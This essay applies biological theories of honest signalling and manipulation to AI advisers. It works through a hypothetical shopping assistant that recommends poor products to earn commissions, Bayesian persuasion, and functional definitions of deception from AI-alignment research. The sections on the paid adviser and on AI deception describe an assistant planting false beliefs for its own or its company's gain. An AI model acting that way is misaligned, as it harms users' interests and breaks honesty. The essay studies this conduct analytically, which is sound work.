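# Telling honest signalling from manipulation when AI systems influence human beliefs

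## How biologists distinguish signals, cues and manipulation

Honest signalling and manipulation are both ways to change what another party believes or does. Roughly, an honest signal gives its receiver usable information about some fact, while manipulation gets the receiver to do something for the sender's benefit. Biologists have argued about the difference since the 1970s, because animals advertise, threaten, beg and warn, and it is not obvious why other animals should believe them. The difference now has practical importance for artificial intelligence, because people ask AI systems what to buy and whether a news story is true, and the company that runs a system may earn more from one answer than from another.

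To tell honest signalling from manipulation, a biologist might ask whether the receiver ends up better off, whether the sender profits from a false belief, whether the signal would survive once receivers had adapted to it, or what a cheat would stand to lose. Philosophers, who mostly write about people, ask whether the influence bypasses a person's reasoning. The same piece of advice can pass one test and fail another. Few authors have applied the biological tests to AI, and the people who devised them had frogs, deer and birds in mind, so the terms need to be explained with animal examples first.

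### From shared information to influence

According to *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010), ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, once assumed that signals benefited both sender and receiver. They thought that the sender broadcast its internal state, that the receiver responded in a way that suited that state, and that evolution made signals less ambiguous and more effective at a distance. Niko Tinbergen, a leading ethologist, wrote in 1964 that the receiver responds so that "the welfare of the species is promoted".

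Natural selection generally favours traits that help the individuals who carry them, and an individual often does better by hiding the truth. A stag that signals its weakness, for example, loses the contest. Hurd compares a threat display to a bid in an auction that goes to whoever will escalate furthest. In such an auction, an animal that announces its true bid lets its rival go slightly higher every time.

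In their 1978 paper "Animal signals: Information or manipulation?", the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that signals exist because they make other animals behave in ways that benefit the sender. Scarantino (2013), in *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, retells their example of a male cricket. He could in principle roll a female along the ground into his burrow, but he sings instead, and she walks there under her own power. Likewise, telling a man to go and jump in the lake is a signal, but pushing him in is not. The sender need only benefit on average, so an alarm call that gets one caller eaten still counts as a signal if callers usually gain. Dawkins and Krebs were scathing about the idea that signals share information, writing, "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information".

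The ethologist Robert Hinde complained in 1981 that Dawkins and Krebs were attacking a "straw man". Ethologists had mostly studied animals torn between attacking and retreating, and such an animal can hardly tell others what it will do next when it cannot predict that itself. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, partly agree with Hinde, since Tinbergen did not always write about the good of the species, but they think the cooperative view was overturned anyway. The field evidence seemed at first to favour Dawkins and Krebs. In 1979 Peter Caryl examined the data on threat displays in birds and found few displays, if any, that preceded an attack more than half the time. Reviews in the early 2000s softened that result, finding that the displays do predict escalation, consistently but weakly.

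The pure manipulation view, though, doesn't account for how receivers evolve. If a male's call on average gives a female no useful information, females that ignore it do better, ignoring it spreads, and males eventually gain nothing by calling. Searcy and Nowicki point out that the 1978 argument, taken to its conclusion, leaves it unclear why animals signal at all.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, repaired the theory by pairing manipulation with "mind-reading", which means using statistical regularities to predict what another animal will do next. This requires no concept of a mind. A dog bares its teeth before it bites, so an animal that notices the teeth can get away in time. But once other animals back off at the sight of teeth, a dog can gain by baring them even when it doesn't intend to bite. Krebs and Dawkins write that the receiver's habit of reading others gives the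 manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". On this account, animals are open to manipulation largely because they can predict what others will do, an ability that normally benefits them.

Krebs and Dawkins expected that where interests conflict, an arms race between senders and sceptical receivers should produce loud, repetitive signals that resemble advertising. Where interests coincide, the sender wants to be understood, and signals can shrink to "conspiratorial whispers". The pattern has exceptions. Hurd notes that toxic prey and their predators have largely shared interests, since neither gains if the predator takes a bite, yet the prey's warning colours are conspicuous.

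### Signals, cues and coercion

In 2003, John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that changes how other organisms behave, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response also evolved. Many later writers start from this definition. Maynard Smith and Harper added the condition about the receiver because they realised that without it, their 1995 definition could not distinguish communication from brute force.

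Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language, turned the definition into two yes-or-no questions, which Smit (2016) sets out as a table in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*. The first is whether the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver, and the second is whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected by that behaviour. If both answers are yes, the behaviour is a signal. If only the second is yes, it is a cue, and if only the first is yes, it is coercion.

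| | The response evolved to be affected by the act | The response did not evolve for this |
|---|---|---|
| **The act evolved to affect the receiver** | Signal: a stag roars and its rival retreats | Coercion: a stag shoves its rival backwards |
| **The act did not evolve for this** | Cue: a foraging mouse moves the grass and an owl notices | Neither: a fleeing deer blunders into another and knocks it over |

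The owl example comes from Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*. The mouse gains nothing when the grass moves and would be safer if it stayed still. Smit's table has no row for cases where both answers are no, which is where the blundering deer, a simple accident, would fit.

The same sound can carry both a signal and a cue. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, gives the example of the rattlesnake's rattle, which is a signal because it probably evolved to ward off predators. The rattle also clicks faster when the snake is warm, and warm snakes are more agile and so more dangerous. California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake's rattle. The click rate is a cue for the squirrels because it did not evolve to inform them of the snake's temperature. Cues can also become signals. Smit describes how animals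 that strayed from the centre of their territory may have urinated from fear, how others came to read the smell as a mark of the owner's presence, and how selection on both senders and receivers then turned urine into a boundary marker.

The table has no separate cell for manipulation, and biologists disagree about where to put it. Sperber (2015), in *Key notions in the study of communication*, objected that "coercion" is the wrong word when the effect works through the receiver's perception, and preferred "manipulation". His example was the viceroy butterfly, whose wings resemble those of the poisonous monarch. Birds have a mechanism for recognising and avoiding monarchs, and the viceroy triggers it even though it did not evolve to protect viceroys. (Sperber adds that biologists now dispute whether viceroys are palatable, but the logic of the example still holds.) Scott-Phillips replied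 that the table already covers this case, because a response that evolved for something else does not count as having evolved to be affected by the viceroy's pattern, so the viceroy goes under coercion. Sperber also suspected that there is no sharp line between signalling and manipulation, as when someone expresses a real emotion but exaggerates it a little.

Other biologists define manipulation differently. Dawkins and Krebs, in 1978, treated all signalling as manipulation. Stegmann reports that many later authors reserve the term for cases where responding harms the receiver. Defenders of the manipulation view reject that restriction and point to *Engystomops* frogs. Males of some species in this group add a "chuck" to their mating call. Females prefer calls with chucks, and this preference seems to be older than the chucks, so the males appear to be exploiting an existing bias. The defenders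 claim that this does the females no harm. If they are right, a sender can exploit a receiver without harming it, and a test based only on harm will miss such cases.

### What "honest" means

Biologists use "honest" to describe a correlation, not the intention to tell the truth that the word implies in everyday speech. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal reliable, or honest, when some feature of it consistently correlates with an attribute of the sender or its surroundings, and receivers benefit from knowing that attribute. For example, large male frogs croak at a lower pitch than small ones, so a female that benefits from mating with a large male can use pitch to judge size.

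The correlation between a signal and what it indicates is never perfect, and in frogs it is often rather low. Searcy and Nowicki require a signal to be "honest on average", meaning that the receiver does better overall by attending to it than by ignoring it. They concede that this is difficult to measure in practice.

Stegmann works through an example with red deer that shows what attending to a signal involves. Suppose a stag's rival is as likely to be weak as strong. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones only 5% of the time. The stag hears frequent roaring. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the rival is weak is now

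(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06.

It has fallen from 50% to 6%. A stag that behaves as if it had calculated this will choose its fights better.

A signal can meet this standard even though many uses of it are false. Billings and Blumstein describe white-winged shrikes, which live in flocks with other species and call when they see a predator. They also call when there is no predator, then feed without competition while the rest of the flock dives for cover. Hurd cites studies of birds in which about half of all alarm calls were false in this way. He doubts that "deceived" is the right word for a flock that has adapted to such odds, since its members are taking a known risk. He compares this to an imaginary city where 5% of the $20 notes are counterfeit and any $20 note buys $19 of value. People go on accepting the notes, and nobody expects more than $19 for one.

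Hurd's argument is persuasive if the receiver knows the odds, but much less so otherwise. A bird hearing an unfamiliar caller, or a person using new software, may well not know them.

Deception, defined functionally, doesn't require intention either. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal deceptive when the receiver responds in a way that would suit a different situation and the sender benefits from that response. If the sender doesn't benefit, they call the false signal an error. They consider it "largely irrelevant" whether the sender can form a plan or the receiver a belief, because the costs and benefits of a false alarm are the same either way. This definition is useful for studying AI systems because researchers can apply it without first settling whether a language model has intentions, which is hard to do.

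### Information or influence?

Biologists still disagree about whether to define signals in terms of information, an argument that Dawkins and Krebs started in 1978. Some, like Daniel Otte in 1974, have held that signals evolved because they convey information. Others, like Maynard Smith and Harper, define signals without mentioning information, although both men thought signals had to carry some. Billings and Blumstein list eight definitions published between 1978 and 2011 and report no consensus. Recent reviews also differ. *Non‐verbal effecting*, from 2024, describes signals as expressions that evolved for their effect on others, while *The Complexity of Communication in Mammals*, from 2026, treats communication as the transmission of information from sender to receiver.

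Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan have been the sharpest critics of using "information" to explain animal communication. They complain that biologists rarely define the word and that it brings in an unstated comparison with human language. Owren and Rendall argue that many primate calls affect listeners more directly. A shriek with an abrupt onset acts on the listener's hearing and arousal, much as a slammed door does, and there is no message to decode.

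Sound alone does not explain these reactions, because similar sounds often produce different reactions and different sounds similar ones. Vervet monkeys run into the bushes when they hear the alarm call for an eagle, but vervets already in the bushes usually do nothing. In 1999, Klaus Zuberbühler and colleagues played Diana monkeys one sound for five minutes, until they stopped reacting, and then played an eagle's shriek. Monkeys that had grown used to the males' leopard alarm reacted to the shriek, but those that had grown used to the eagle alarm did not, although that alarm and the shriek sound quite different. They seem to have taken both sounds to mean that an eagle was near. The evidence that signals carry information looks strong for these calls, at least, but other signals, such as the frogs' chucks, may not work this way.

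Scarantino proposes a compromise in which a signal is something specialised for influencing receivers *by* carrying information to them. One thing carries information about another, in his sense, simply if learning of the first changes the probability of the second. The benefit to the sender explains why the signal exists, and the change in probability explains how it works. This definition includes deceptive signals. An anglerfish's lure looks like a worm, and since most worm-like things are worms, seeing the lure raises the probability that a worm is there, even though it isn't. The definition also excludes shoving, which Scarantino thinks Maynard Smith and Harper's definition fails to do, since a weaker stag that keeps getting shoved learns to give way to the stronger one, and that response has very likely evolved too.

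Whether a behaviour counts as communication can depend on the definition. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, gives the example of an involuntary groan. On the informational view, the groan communicates because it accompanies pain. On the biological view, it may not communicate if groans did not evolve to affect anyone. Palazzolo also argues that the biological definitions fit human language badly, because people acquire words and the habit of responding to them from their culture rather than their genes.

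The same objection applies with more force to an AI system, which has no genes. To apply the definitions to AI, we have to read "evolved because of its effect" as "exists because of its effect", and let training and learning stand in for natural selection. These biologists did not propose this extension, but it gives sensible results. An assistant's recommendation is a signal if training has kept it because of what it gets users to do, and if users heed recommendations because doing so has benefited them before. If the assistant places an order without asking, that is closer to the shove. A user who has noticed that the assistant takes longer over questions it tends to get wrong is using a cue.

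### The paid adviser

A small numerical example lets us compare the tests. An AI shopping assistant earns a commission of 1 each time a user buys a product it recommended. The user cannot judge the product before paying and knows only that 40% of such products are good and 60% are poor. Buying a good one is worth +10 to her, buying a poor one −10, and not buying 0.

Without advice she should keep her money. The expected value of buying is

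0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = 4 − 6 = −2,

which is worse than the 0 she gets by walking away. The assistant then earns nothing, so it has a reason to speak, and she has a reason to listen if it can tell good products from poor ones.

Suppose the assistant recommends every good product and also a fraction *x* of the poor ones, in exactly the same words. Out of 100 products, 40 are good. With *x* = 0, the assistant recommends only those 40. With *x* = 0.5, it recommends 70, of which 30 are poor. With *x* = 1, it recommends all 100, and the user learns nothing from the recommendation. If she buys whatever it recommends, its commission rises from 40 to 70 to 100. Each extra poor product earns the assistant 1 and costs her 10.

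A recommendation raises the probability that the product is good whenever *x* is below 1, so it carries information by Scarantino's standard. But if *x* is above 0, some recommendations are false and benefit the assistant. At what value of *x* does the advice become manipulation, and by which test?

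## First view: an honest signal leaves the receiver better off

On this view, the shopping assistant's advice becomes manipulation once the user would do just as well to ignore it. The test is how the advice affects the user, regardless of the assistant's motives or whether each recommendation is true. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to individual users, takes a similar view. It defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers. Evaluators therefore can't identify manipulation just by detecting influence, because the difference depends on "whose interests it serves".

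### Reliable, and honest on average

Biologists have a more exact version. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of a reliable signal requires that the signal correlate with some trait and that the receiver benefit from knowing about that trait. That benefit determines what the signal is "supposed to" convey. Even if deep croaks go with large frogs and females prefer deep croaks, females might need to know a male's age rather than his size. To find out, a researcher has to measure whether females do better with larger mates or with older ones.

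If correlation with the world were enough to make a signal honest, many true but useless signals would count as honest. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) points out that the time of sunrise on Mars contains as much information, in the engineer's sense, as the time of sunrise on Earth, but hardly any species on Earth can use it. Similarly, an assistant that answered a question about a blender with the factory's correct address would be giving the user true information that doesn't help them.

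Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen argued in 1993 that stable signals need not be honest every time. Under their "honest on average" standard, receivers must do better overall by attending to a signal than by ignoring it.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues are among the few who have applied Searcy and Nowicki's definition to AI, in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They think it "carries over well" to an AI sender and a human receiver. They let the system's designer decide exactly what "consistently" means, and give the honest-on-average reading as one option.

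One strength of this view is that it tolerates error, as any workable standard must, since even a very good doctor sometimes recommends a treatment that fails. It also fits with why receivers respond to signals at all, which is that responding has benefited them. And a researcher can apply it by comparing people who received the advice with people who did not.

### The value of listening

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give the standard formula for the value of information, which is the best expected payoff with a signal minus the best expected payoff without it:

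V = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ Σ_w p(w|s) u(a, w) − maxₐ Σ_w p(w) u(a, w)

Here *w* is the state of the world, *s* the signal, *a* the receiver's action and *u* the payoff. In the first half, the receiver can choose a different action for each signal, while in the second she must choose one action for all signals. In their example, an organism can develop in one of two ways. The first earns 5 in one kind of year and 1 in the other, and the second earns 1 and 3 respectively. If both kinds of year are equally likely, the organism should always develop the first way, for an average of 3. With a perfect forecast it could match its form to the year and average 4, so the forecast is worth 1.

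For the shopping assistant's user, the second half of the formula is 0, since without advice she keeps her money. If she buys whatever the assistant recommends, her average payoff is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6*x* × 10 = 4 − 6*x*.

A user does better by following the assistant than by ignoring it until *x* reaches 2/3. A user who never buys makes the right choice 60% of the time, because 60% of the products are poor. A user who follows the assistant is right in a fraction 1 − 0.6*x* of cases, which falls to 60% at *x* = 2/3. In *What makes information valuable*, McLinn and Stephens made a similar prediction for their experiments with captive blue jays, that an animal should follow a signal when the signal's reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment.

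The formula assumes that the receiver responds as well as possible. She can always ignore a signal, so V is never negative. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* describes the corresponding result in biology, that free information never lowers an animal's reproductive value. But a user who doesn't know *x* may go on buying when *x* is 1, and she then loses 2 per session on average. To detect that loss, an evaluator has to measure what users get from the choices they actually make. Reading the advice also takes time, and if that time is worth 0.5 to the user, listening is no longer worthwhile once *x* reaches about 0.58.

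Information can even hurt a receiver who uses it well, if others adjust to her having it. Lachmann (2013), in *The value of information in signals and cues*, imagines two females choosing between a good male and a poor one. A female gets a payoff of 5 if she has the good male to herself, 1 if she has the poor one to herself, and 2 if she shares the good one. If neither can tell the males apart, the second female to choose avoids the first one's choice, and each averages 3. If the first can tell, the second does better to copy her, and both get 2. A shopper could suffer similarly if sellers raised the price of whatever AI assistants recommended.

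### What an average hides

At *x* = 1/3, the user's average payoff is 2, but in 20 out of 100 sessions she buys a poor product that the assistant recommended for the commission. The test pools those sessions with the 40 in which she buys a good product, and passes all 60 because the average payoff is above zero.

A defender can reply that she is taking a good bet, like birds that dive for cover even though many alarms are false. That reply is fair if the mistakes are small and spread evenly. But suppose the assistant is honest with half its users, who gain 4 each, and recommends everything to the other half, who lose 2 each. The average is 1, so the assistant passes the test, although half its users would be better off without it. The obvious fix is to calculate the average separately for each group, but someone has to guess which groups matter, and an assistant that personalises its answers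 could treat every user differently.

Averages also mislead when losses compound. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues note that in an environment that varies from year to year and affects everyone alike, evolution favours long-term growth, since one year of zero fitness ends a lineage however good the other years were. Similarly, suppose a financial adviser's tips multiply a client's savings by 1.5 four times out of five and by 0.1 one time in five. The tips raise her savings by 22% a round on average, but if she reinvests everything, she can expect her savings to shrink by about 13% a round over the long run.

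An average also can't show that the doctor didn't know the treatment would fail, but the assistant could tell that the product was poor.

### Persuasion that leaves the receiver with nothing

At *x* = 2/3, the user gains nothing from the advice, while the assistant's expected commission per session has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes the same arrangement between a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, so with no evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor must report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses which investigation to run.

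A fully revealing investigation would get the prosecutor convictions in 30% of cases. His best choice is one that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely when she sees an incriminating result, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

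The shopping assistant at *x* = 2/3 is in the same position as the prosecutor. It recommends 40 good products and 40 poor ones, so a recommended product has an even chance of being good, and buying it is worth 0 on average. If *x* were any higher, a user who knew it would stop buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent between two actions takes the one the sender prefers, but the assistant's success barely depends on this assumption. At *x* = 0.65 it still earns 0.79 per session and the user gains 0.1, so its advice is honest on average.

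The same result holds beyond this example. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that knows a string of yes-or-no facts and a user who tries to guess them. The AI's objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. When the facts are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the user guessing no better than she would have without it. If each of ten independent facts has a 40% chance of being a yes, she expects six right answers either way, while full disclosure would have given her ten. When the facts are related, she can gain something, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that her score never rises by more than half.

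Whether real assistants could reach this optimum depends on commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. A shopping assistant without that constraint would gain by recommending every poor product, so *x* would rise to 1. A user who understood this would stop listening, and the commissions would stop too. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that language models are in the same position as this assistant, because they speak after seeing the facts and cannot commit to an externally verified policy. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on human ratings shapes a model's wording into a persuasive policy of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) brings the two positions closer by showing that a sender who experiments in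 private and chooses which results to reveal can, under a simple condition, do as well as one with full commitment.

Both sides seem partly right. Training does fix a policy, at least until the next update. But the judge in the example knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and few users know how a company trained its assistant.

### Ignoring the adviser, or hearing an honest one

The verdict at *x* = 2/3 depends on the baseline for the user's outcome. She is no worse off than if she had ignored the assistant, but an honest assistant would have given her 4, so she has lost all the value the advice could have had.

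| Fraction of poor products recommended (*x*) | User's payoff (ignoring gives 0) | Shortfall from honest advice | Assistant's commission | Sessions ending in a bad purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 1, if she keeps buying | −2 | 6 | 1.0 | 60% |

The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues shows how far apart the two comparisons can be. They gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 to report to a receiver who wanted to guess it, and told each model that it would score best if the guess came out too high by a set amount. Theory predicts vague messages in this situation. The models mostly reported the true number plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.12, a receiver who takes the report at face value has a squared error of about 0.014. One who ignores it and always guesses 0.5 has an average squared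 error of about 0.083. The inflated report is far better than nothing, and worse than the truth. (A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and lose nothing.)

Biologists have good reason to compare responding to a signal with ignoring it, since that comparison determines whether natural selection keeps receivers responding. They also don't expect rivals or suitors to volunteer everything they know. Searcy and Nowicki consider an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays silent about smaller finds. Other animals would gain from hearing about the smaller finds too, but the call is still reliable, and Searcy and Nowicki don't regard the silence as deceptive. Kenton and colleagues, however, argue that withholding a signal can count as deception when an AI system does it, because people want AI systems to cooperate with them. The same reasoning favours comparing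 an assistant with an honest assistant rather than with ignoring it, although Kenton and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

Another problem with the ignoring baseline is that it depends on the user's alternatives. Suppose she could once get a payoff of 1 from independent review sites, so the assistant had to keep *x* below 1/2 to be worth hearing. If the sites close because everyone now asks assistants, the limit rises to 2/3, and an assistant with *x* = 0.6 now counts as honest on average without having changed.

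The honest baseline also has problems. It is strict, because any poor product recommended for the commission leaves the user worse off than honest advice would, and most advertising would fail the test. The honest adviser's knowledge also has to be limited, because any real adviser would look bad next to one who knew everything. A sensible comparison is with the same assistant, with the same knowledge and no commission. More seriously, the test is circular, because it uses "honest" to define honesty. Comparing with whatever advice would serve the user best avoids this, but that advice might include a helpful falsehood, which the next view of manipulation treats differently.

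The right way to decide whether to listen to an assistant is to compare listening with ignoring it. To decide whether the assistant is taking advantage of its user, it seems better, despite these difficulties, to compare it with an assistant that earns no commission.

### What counts as better off

In biology, a receiver benefits if its genes become more common in later generations. This measure doesn't work for people, since accurate advice about contraception would count as harmful. Testers still need another measure of benefit because, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), whether manipulation has a harmful outcome depends on the target's self-interest.

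Kenton and colleagues list several things that "what a human wants" might mean, including instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that choices reveal, informed preferences, well-being and the values of society. The list draws on earlier work by one of them, Iason Gabriel, who thought the values of society might suit AI alignment best. The meanings closer to the individual are more useful here, because the question is whether a particular user gained.

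Stated preference is the easiest measure of benefit to collect. If a user asks for headphones under $50 and the assistant talks her into a $300 pair, it has failed her. But people often consult an adviser because they don't yet know what they want, as when a student asks an AI which career to pursue. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that while a person's future is still taking shape, one can't judge assistance only by how well it advances a stated goal.

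Later endorsement partly addresses this. If she is still glad of the $300 headphones a year later, perhaps the assistant was right. But the assistant's influence may have produced that endorsement. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises this objection to preference satisfaction in general, arguing that satisfying a preference an AI system induced is not the same as flourishing. It holds that the preferences that matter are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Approval right after a conversation is even weaker evidence, and companies train AI systems on something close to it.

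A person's informed preference is what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts. This fits the commission example well, because anyone who knew that a product was poor would decline it. In harder cases, nobody can observe what she would want if she were fully informed, so someone has to estimate it, and a company that stands to earn a commission is a bad choice for that job. Welfare, meaning health, money or friendships, is easier to measure from outside, but a person may knowingly prefer something that is bad for her.

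That last possibility could be criticised as paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when it might be acceptable for an AI system to resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should decide what flourishing is. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a milder "liberal paternalism", which leaves every option open but steers people by how it presents the options.

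Defenders of welfare-based design have responded to the worry about autonomy. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, proposes letting users choose how the assistant relates to them, see its reasons for pushing back, and reverse the setting. It concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes making an assistant a fiduciary, which must put the user's best interests first, as a trustee or lawyer must. It argues that a fiduciary gives guidance but is not a moral authority.

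Measuring how users fare is also different from steering them. A researcher who finds that an assistant's users end up poorer has not overridden anyone's choice, and may still think the assistant should do as they ask. This reply weakens once a company trains its model on the researcher's measure, because the measure then shapes what users hear. Relying on stated preferences does not entirely avoid the problem either, because someone must still decide whether what a user asks for tonight outranks the budget she set last month.

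## Second view: manipulation is a false belief that pays the sender

An assistant that recommends every good product and a third of the poor ones leaves its users better off on average, so it passes the first test. Many people would still object to the 20 sessions in every 100 in which it recommends a poor product for the commission. On the second view they are right, because each of those recommendations gives the user a false belief that the assistant profits from. That makes it manipulative even if she gains over the long run. The researchers who developed this view mostly call such signals deceptive, and some of them treat manipulation as a wider category.

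### Deception without intention

Philosophers have traditionally held that to deceive someone is to cause her, intentionally, to believe something false. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that this excludes fireflies and butterflies, which mislead other animals without intending anything. The functional definition that Searcy and Nowicki use avoids this problem. In full, it has three conditions:

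1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

*Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes an experiment with capuchin monkeys that fits these conditions. Researchers put pieces of banana on feeding platforms. Low-ranking monkeys sometimes gave the burst of "hiccups" that normally warns of a predator on the ground. Dominant monkeys nearby fled about 40% of the time, and the caller grabbed the banana. Here Y is the hiccups and X is a predator.

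Searcy and Nowicki adapted this definition from one that Mitchell published in 1986, adding the requirement that the signaller benefit in order to exclude errors. Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can replace intention in the traditional definition. If a sender benefits from misleading others, natural selection or learning will tend to make the signal recur, so the receiver is not misled by accident.

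The definition's weak point is the phrase "appropriate if Y meant X". Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, notes that fleeing would be an appropriate response to an alarm call if the call meant that a truck full of poachers was coming. The absence of poachers doesn't make the call deceptive. Before applying the definition, someone has to decide what the signal means. Searcy and Nowicki infer the meaning from what usually accompanies the signal and how receivers respond.

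The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to do without meanings. In *Signals* (2008), he measures the information in a signal by how much the signal changes probabilities, which works even for bacteria. In the 2010 version of the book, which Fallis and Lewis quote, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures the sender's gain and the receiver's loss against what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth.

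Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but think Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the same is true of the second. The ball is under only one of them, so the empty cup has raised the probability of something false and counts as misleading under Skyrms's rule, although you have plainly learned something.

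They propose that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results. If the ball is under the second cup, the score before you look is

(1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67,

and afterwards it is (1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0² = 0.5. Lower is better, so lifting the cup helped. Philosophers disagree about which measure of accuracy is best, but the main candidates agree about this case, and they always agree when there are only two possible states.

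Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In one of their games, the sender would get 4 from a misleading signal, 0 from the truth, and 12 from a signal that carries no information. Skyrms counts the misleading signal as beneficial because it does better than the truth. But selection would work against it, so it may be only a mistake. Fallis and Lewis require the benefit to explain why the sender uses the signal.

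### One false recommendation at a time

Fallis and Lewis's measure is easy to apply to the paid adviser, although they don't discuss AI. At *x* = 1/3, the assistant recommends 40 good products and 20 poor ones out of 100. A user who knows this raises her probability that a product is good from 0.40 to 0.67 when she hears a recommendation. If the product is poor, the squared error in her probability rises from 0.16 to 0.44. The assistant earns its commission, and she loses 10. This recommendation is deceptive by Searcy and Nowicki's definition and by Skyrms's. It is also deceptive by Fallis and Lewis's if the commission explains why the assistant made it.

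Over all 100 sessions, however, her average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.13, because most recommendations are true and when the assistant doesn't recommend a product, she knows for certain that it is poor.

| Fraction of poor products recommended (*x*) | User's belief that a recommended product is good | False recommendations per 100 sessions | Squared error after a false one (0.16 before) | Average squared error (0.24 without advice) |
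|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A receiver who knows the odds never becomes less accurate or loses money, on average, by listening. An evaluator who averages accuracy over sessions would therefore never find deception in this example, and would have to look at individual messages to find it.

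The table also shows that a false recommendation does the most damage when it comes from a usually honest assistant. At *x* = 1 the assistant recommends everything, so its recommendation doesn't change the beliefs of users who know its policy, and it doesn't deceive them. Fallis and Lewis accept that, in general, a signal sent in every state is uninformative rather than misleading.

That result depends on the user knowing *x*. Fallis and Lewis assume a receiver who responds as if she knew the sender's strategy, because they want examples of deception that don't depend on ignorance. But users of a new assistant mostly don't know its strategy. In 2016 Gregory McWhirter proposed a definition that suits them better, in which a deceptive sender benefits from using a signal differently from senders in general. If most assistants have *x* = 0.1, a user who hears a recommendation will be about 87%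 confident in the product, but if this assistant has *x* = 1, the real chance is still 40%. An evaluator can't detect this from the assistant's policy alone, and has to ask users what they believe before and after the advice.

### The definition in AI research

Kenton and colleagues adopted Searcy and Nowicki's three conditions for AI systems, adding that withholding a signal can also deceive. They suggest two ways to define benefit for an AI system. The first is that the system benefits if it does better on its training objective, for example by earning more reward. Developers chose that objective and can inspect it. The second is to infer a goal from how the system behaves in situations unlike its training.

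The first option gives odd results when the company and its model benefit from different things. Suppose a company trains its shopping assistant on users' ratings and collects commissions. A false recommendation that earns a commission without raising the ratings does nothing for the training objective, so Kenton and colleagues would have to call it an error. It seems better to count the company's gains as well, at least when the company uses sales figures to decide which version of the assistant to keep. The commissions then explain why the false recommendations persist, which is what Fallis and Lewis wanted the benefit condition to capture.

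Kenton and colleagues deliberately leave harm to the receiver out of their definition of deception, so white lies count. They would rather people knew whether an AI system's statements are true, and they expect AI systems can usually help people without deceiving them. Fallis and Lewis also leave harm out, but because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender sent the signal.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of research on the subject, also start from animal signalling. They call a signal deceptive if

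1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain,
2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and
3. the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own belief, even if it happens to be true.

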